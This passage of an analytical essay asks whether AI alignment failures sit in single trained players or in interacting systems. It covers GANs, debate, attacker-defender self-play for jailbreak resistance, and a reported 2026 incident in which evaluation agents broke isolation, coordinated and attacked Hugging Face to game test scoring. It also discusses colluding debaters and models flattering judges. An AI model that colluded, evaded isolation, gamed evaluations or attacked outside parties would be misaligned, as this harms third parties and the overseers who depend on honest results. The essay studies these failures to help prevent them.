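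So some markets have an objective in the formal sense and others don't, even when the traders have the same tastes. This also makes it risky to describe a whole economy as one person, as many economic models do. Alan Kirman argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that a group of people who each maximise something need not behave like any single maximiser. Even if the group does at first, the single maximiser may react differently to a new policy, and may prefer a policy that every member of the group dislikes.

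Scarf's market illustrates the objection. He lists a market with a single consumer among the cases in which prices are sure to settle, so an economist who replaced his three consumers with one representative would predict stable prices, whatever the representative's tastes. Kirman's worry about new policies is also why the test for collective agents compares the two models both before and after changes.

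### A training run has an owner

Even where a market has no objective, the result doesn't carry over directly to joint training. Traders have their own preferences, which nobody chose to make the market work. A government can tax trade in Scarf's market, but it can't change consumers' preferences to make prices settle. In a GAN, one developer writes both losses and can add a penalty that makes training converge instead of circling endlessly, change the order of the updates, or keep the best saved generator and discard the discriminator.

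Developers can also end self-play training when they decide the program is strong enough. Real markets have no such end point, and nobody can say that prices have reached the result the market exists to produce.

This makes a training run look more like what Hayek calls an economy in the strict sense, though it doesn't fit that description well either. Hayek says the members of such an organisation must serve its ranking of ends in everything they do, and only the managers' knowledge affects its decisions. But a discriminator is trained only to tell real images from fakes, and it may find flaws that no developer has noticed. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the players found strategies their developers had not foreseen.

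Hayek's lecture contains a better comparison. Before he turns to markets, he mentions sporting events, examinations, government contracts and prizes for poems, which people organise because they don't know beforehand who will do best. The organiser of a poetry prize sets the rules, picks the judges and announces when the contest is over, while each poet tries to win. The organiser can say what the contest is for, but nobody has that role for the price of grain.

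## Which level matters for alignment

The developer of a GAN or a self-play program can change any part of the training run, and so has to decide whether to look for problems in the player that comes out of training or in the system that the players form together. There are good arguments for both, and they concern different failures.

### The case for the player

Developers usually release only one player. People who use an image GAN, for example, get the generator without the discriminator. If alignment is about the effects that AI systems have on people, then the generator is the part that matters here, because it has those effects.

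Some of the most serious worries about AI also concern behaviour that needs a planner. To deceive someone, a system has to predict what that person will believe and choose its words accordingly. A single network can do something like that prediction, since the Leela chess network represents a move it will make after its opponent replies. But a joint training process that circles an equilibrium doesn't compare alternatives.

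Developers can also rewrite a player's loss. If a self-play program learns to win by stalling, they can add a term to its loss that penalizes stalling. When the joint process has no potential function, it has no loss of its own for them to edit.

The trouble with this view is that a player's loss depends on opponents that no longer exist. Suppose an auditor receives a finished generator and the formula for its loss. The formula contains the discriminator, so the auditor can't compute a picture's loss without one. If a discriminator saved halfway through training gives a picture a score of 0.05 and the last discriminator gives it 0.40, the picture's loss is 1.50 against the first and 0.46 against the second, and the auditor can't tell from the formula which to use. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its loss compares its answers with fixed labels. The problem is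 worse in self-play, because a network's average loss against its own copy is zero however it plays.

So the auditor cannot learn from a written objective what the player was trained for. That is a good reason not to infer a player's goal from its loss, but the auditor can still examine the player itself, as researchers did with KataGo by training new adversaries to beat it. Developers could make such audits easier by saving earlier opponents, which show what the player had to cope with at different points in training.

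### The case for the whole

Joint training can go somewhere that no player aims at. Imagine three news sites, each with a model that writes headlines and keeps training after release. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for how alarming each site's headlines are. Site 1 wants to be one notch more alarming than site 2, site 2 one notch more than site 3, and site 3 one notch more than site 1:

ℓ₁ = ½(x₁ − x₂ − 1)², ℓ₂ = ½(x₂ − x₃ − 1)², ℓ₃ = ½(x₃ − x₁ − 1)².

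The push on x₁ is x₂ + 1 − x₁, and the pushes on x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern. If all three start at zero, each rises by 1 per unit of training time indefinitely. Each loss stays at ½ throughout, so a developer who watched only the losses would see three flat lines. The process has no potential, because a change in x₂ affects the push on x₁ but a change in x₁ doesn't affect the push on x₂.

No site wants extreme headlines, and neither do the three sites together, even though the total always rises when none is capped. If a regulator caps site 1 at 5, site 3 settles at 6, site 2 settles at 7, and the escalation ends. A system whose goal was alarm would have kept making the headlines of the two uncapped sites more extreme.

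An auditor who examined the sites one by one would find three modest aims, and one who looked for a goal in the group would find none. Both would wrongly conclude that the arrangement was safe. This suggests that alignment is not only about finding bad goals, at either level. It also involves predicting how the whole system will behave, as engineers calculate how a bridge will move in the wind to keep it from swaying itself to pieces.

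*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, sorts such dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven factors that make them more likely, including emergent agency, in which a group starts to act as an agent. Other factors, such as destabilising dynamics and network effects, can do harm in groups that have no goal. Jørgensen and colleagues cite research in which AI agents that each acted rationally quickly used up a shared resource because they were competing with one another. They also cite a case in which a group got around safeguards and carried out a cyberattack by combining abilities that were harmless separately.

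That last case weakens the argument that planning needs a single planner. Each member may plan only its own part, and the parts can still add up to a plan that no member could have carried out alone or perhaps even thought of.

### Three failures

The two cases differ because they concern different failures. The table gives an example of each failure, a way to recognise it, and a remedy.

| Failure | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
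|---|---|---|---|
| A player has a bad goal | A model trained to win arguments tells people what they want to hear | It does the same with other partners, or with none | Change its loss or its training data, or don't release it |
| A harmful coupling has no goal | The three news sites | Holding one member still stops the harm, and the others don't work around it | Change the connection, for example by comparing each site with a fixed standard |
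| A collective agent has a goal of its own | Two models that should check each other let each other's errors pass, to the benefit of both | When one route is blocked, the members find another to the same outcome | Separate the members, replace one with an unrelated model, or reward each for exposing the other |

Retraining one player may not fix a failure that comes from how the players interact. Retraining site 1 to aim for headlines half a notch above site 2's would only slow the escalation. A small penalty on alarm itself would end it. If each site's loss also included ½cx², where x is the site's own alarm level, all three would settle at 1/c, which is 10 when c is 0.1 and 1 when c is 1. Conversely, cutting the links between players does nothing about a player that is dangerous by itself.

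The same system can also suffer from more than one failure, as AI safety via debate shows.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to get true answers from AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which one gave the most useful true information. Each system's loss is the negative of its chance of winning. The developer wants true answers, but neither loss has a term for truth.

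One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how two players who only want to win could produce it. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob challenges |
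|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. The judge did four additions and checked one number. For the first million numbers, the same procedure would take about 20 rounds. Alice's best opening is the true count, because then Bob has no false half to challenge.

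If debate works as intended, the two debaters together reliably give true answers, although neither aims at truth. Similarly, the two networks in an ideal GAN have opposed losses but together match the data. The developer relies on a property of the pair that a study of one debater's aims would miss.

Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical question and give reasons it might be false. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If the judge already holds a false belief, a debater may win by repeating it, and training would then push both debaters to flatter the judge. This would be the first failure in the table, with the judge as its source.

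Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a network, saw only a few pixels of each image. Two players saw the whole image, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games.

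This is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage in this particular game. We can't conclude much from it about whether two learners would become honest through joint training, because the players weren't trained. They searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, and the researchers decided beforehand which of them would lie. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer a dishonest opponent, and then lose to one. That would be the kind of harmful coupling that self-play has in rock-paper-scissors.

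More recent theory makes the developer's goal precise but leaves this gap. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for questions that have a suitable set of rules, the player who argues for the correct answer can always expect to do better than its opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if the answering player answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium. The condition needs to cover every equilibrium because training might settle at any of them. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes the 2018 paper for never analysing the game formally, and some later work for requiring someone to observe a state of the world that is supposed to be hidden. All of this work concerns equilibria, which joint training may never reach.

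The individual player matters for alignment even when training succeeds. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, one can take a debater's first answer and skip the debate. People then consult one player without its opponent. During training, lying was a bad move because the opponent could rebut it. After release, whether the answers stay honest depends on what the player has learned to do when no opponent can rebut it.

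### Collusion between debaters

The two debaters can't both gain from the debate itself, because anything that lowers one's loss raises the other's. Irving and colleagues add that repeating the debate doesn't change the best strategy, since each round is still zero-sum. Any reason to collude must therefore come from outside the specified loss functions.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim. Bob wins 90 percent of the time if he exposes it, and 50 percent if he lets it stand. On the debate loss alone he should expose it, since that gains him 0.4 of a win on average. Now suppose both debaters have also learned to favour an outcome, such as people trusting AI systems with less supervision, and that Alice's claim would bring it about. If that outcome is worth more to Bob than 0.4 of a win, he does better to keep quiet.

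A colluding player's silence would do more harm than an ordinary mistake. In a game that Irving and colleagues describe, two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player makes a false statement about a pixel and the other doesn't reveal it, the judge takes this as an admission that the statement is true. Two colluding players could therefore make a lie look better supported than one player could alone.

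Such a pair would be one agent in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues if its shared aim predicted what it did when circumstances changed. That aim would be neither the truth nor victory for either side. The danger is probably greatest when one network plays both debaters, because both then have any odd preferences that training left in the network. Two separately trained models would help, though models trained on similar data may also share preferences.

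Developers can check for this by having one debater make false claims about questions with known answers and counting how often the second debater exposes them. If the second debater exposes nearly all false claims about chemistry but few about how much supervision AI systems need, something other than the debate loss is affecting its behavior.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers also set language models against each other to make them refuse harmful requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request so that a harmful one sounds innocent or a harmless one sounds suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate judge model labels the request and the answer. The defender's loss is low if its answer does no harm, and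 if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite loss. Half of the original requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every request. The proof assumes that a refusal always has a loss of 0 for the defender and a harmful answer has a loss above 0. The defender can guarantee a loss of 0 by always refusing, so at equilibrium its average loss is at most 0. If some request still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send that request every time and push the defender's average loss above 0. The attacker would gain by changing its strategy while the defender kept its own, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

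The guarantee covers only equilibria, and "safe" means whatever the judge model classifies as safe. The losses used in practice also have extra terms, such as one that stops the attacker from changing what a request is really asking for, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The results for the largest of the five models, which has 14 billion parameters, show how far training got. The first two columns of figures give the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded on two sets of tests. The last column gives how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of the stronger GPT-4o on ordinary requests.

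| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Attacker and defender together | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Attacker and defender together, no practice on ordinary requests | 5.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% |

The second and third rows also include training on the model's original answers to ordinary requests, which keeps it useful for conversation. Training both roles together clearly worked better than training the defender against fixed attacks. But more than a third of the attacks in the harder set still succeeded, so the model was far from the equilibrium the proof describes. The gains remained when other judges scored the answers, so it's unlikely that the model had only learned to get high scores from the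 judge it trained with.

Joint training also changed the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks used a single tactic, because training did not push it to find others while that one kept working. When both roles were learning, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of attacks.

One network plays both roles, and only its instructions determine which, so training a good defender also produces a practised attacker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the attacks against less secure models. An audit of this player therefore has to cover its behaviour in both roles and when it has been assigned neither.

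*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) instead trains two agents in a game where both can win, deliberately giving the pair a common aim of producing safe answers without unnecessary refusals. But neither agent gains by showing that the other is wrong, as a debater would, so an error that suits them both is more likely to survive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents acted together against their developer's intentions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.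 About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they wanted to find out how to get a false solution accepted. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some agents handed out work to others. The group reached results that a single agent probably couldn't have, often because some members ran experiments that risked failing their own task.

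OpenAI was evaluating these agents, and they were not players in a joint training process. No agent's loss depended on another's parameters, so the incident is not evidence about potentials or cycles. It is relevant to whether a group of trained systems can have a goal of its own, and to where a developer should intervene.

Several observers described the incident at the level of the group. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes OpenAI's phrase "automated agent collective". In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, remarks that the agents put collective effort above individual goals. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, however, says that the agents were pursuing "their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", a goal each agent could have had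 alone.

### A group's goal, or the same training many times over

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. If 700 copies of the same program face similar problems and read the same messages, it is no surprise that they make the same choice. We can explain why 700 identical thermostats all switch on during a cold night without saying they have a goal. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it. Similar training predicts that figure as well as a shared goal does.

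The agents had also read the same paper about the test, which led them to believe, mistakenly, that the scoring would reject any agent that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built this check. Hundreds of agents acting on the same false belief look coordinated even if each reached it independently.

The sacrifices are harder to explain this way, since an agent that cared only about its own result would not risk it for others. Part of the explanation is that some agents had little to lose. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent's reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

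Low prospects reduce what an agent gives up by making a sacrifice, but the agents also needed some regard for one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and that an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The agent would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 between them. A purely selfish agent would still refuse. An agent that gave another's pass even 1 percent of the weight of its own would agree, because 1 percent of 3 is 0.03, which is more than 0.02.

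That regard may have come from training. OpenAI says that in some of its training samples, models can delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that this kind of cooperative training teaches models to give up their own reward when the group gains more. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate this hypothesis. If it is right, earlier joint training did matter, because it left each member with this habit.

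If a group has a goal of its own, its members should keep working for it after their own tasks are done. The LessWrong post says that the agents did this, but rarely. The group should also replace members who drop out. The agent that started the message board handed its work to a successor with more computing time, which looks like an organisation outliving its founder. But when many runs ended on 12 July, including those of the main coordinators, activity on the attack fell sharply and didn't recover. The attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for, so either that failure or the loss of agents could explain the drop.

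A comparison with unrelated models would help. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* comes from a project in which models from several companies work alongside one another. Some of those models drifted from their assigned goals, but the project's observers had not seen any drift toward goals for the collective. This fits the idea that similar training was important. The evidence is weak because the Village agents also had different tasks and no test they were desperate to pass.

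On balance, similar training and a shared predicament explain why so many agents joined, while the group mainly helps explain what they did next, such as dividing up the work and deciding which experiments to run. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the problem was in the members, OpenAI should train its models to refuse other agents' invitations to cheat. Better isolation would have been enough if the problem was in the group, although an isolated agent with the same habits might still have cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, the members recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined anyway, which is a fault in each player regardless of the group's role.

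A further experiment could help separate the effect of shared training from that of the situation and the group. It would run the same test with a group of copies, a group of unrelated models, and a group of copies whose messages carry no promise of benefit to others. If the unrelated models organised themselves just as readily, the situation and the group would have to explain the behaviour more than shared training does. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because they had no way to run the research model that made up most of the original group.
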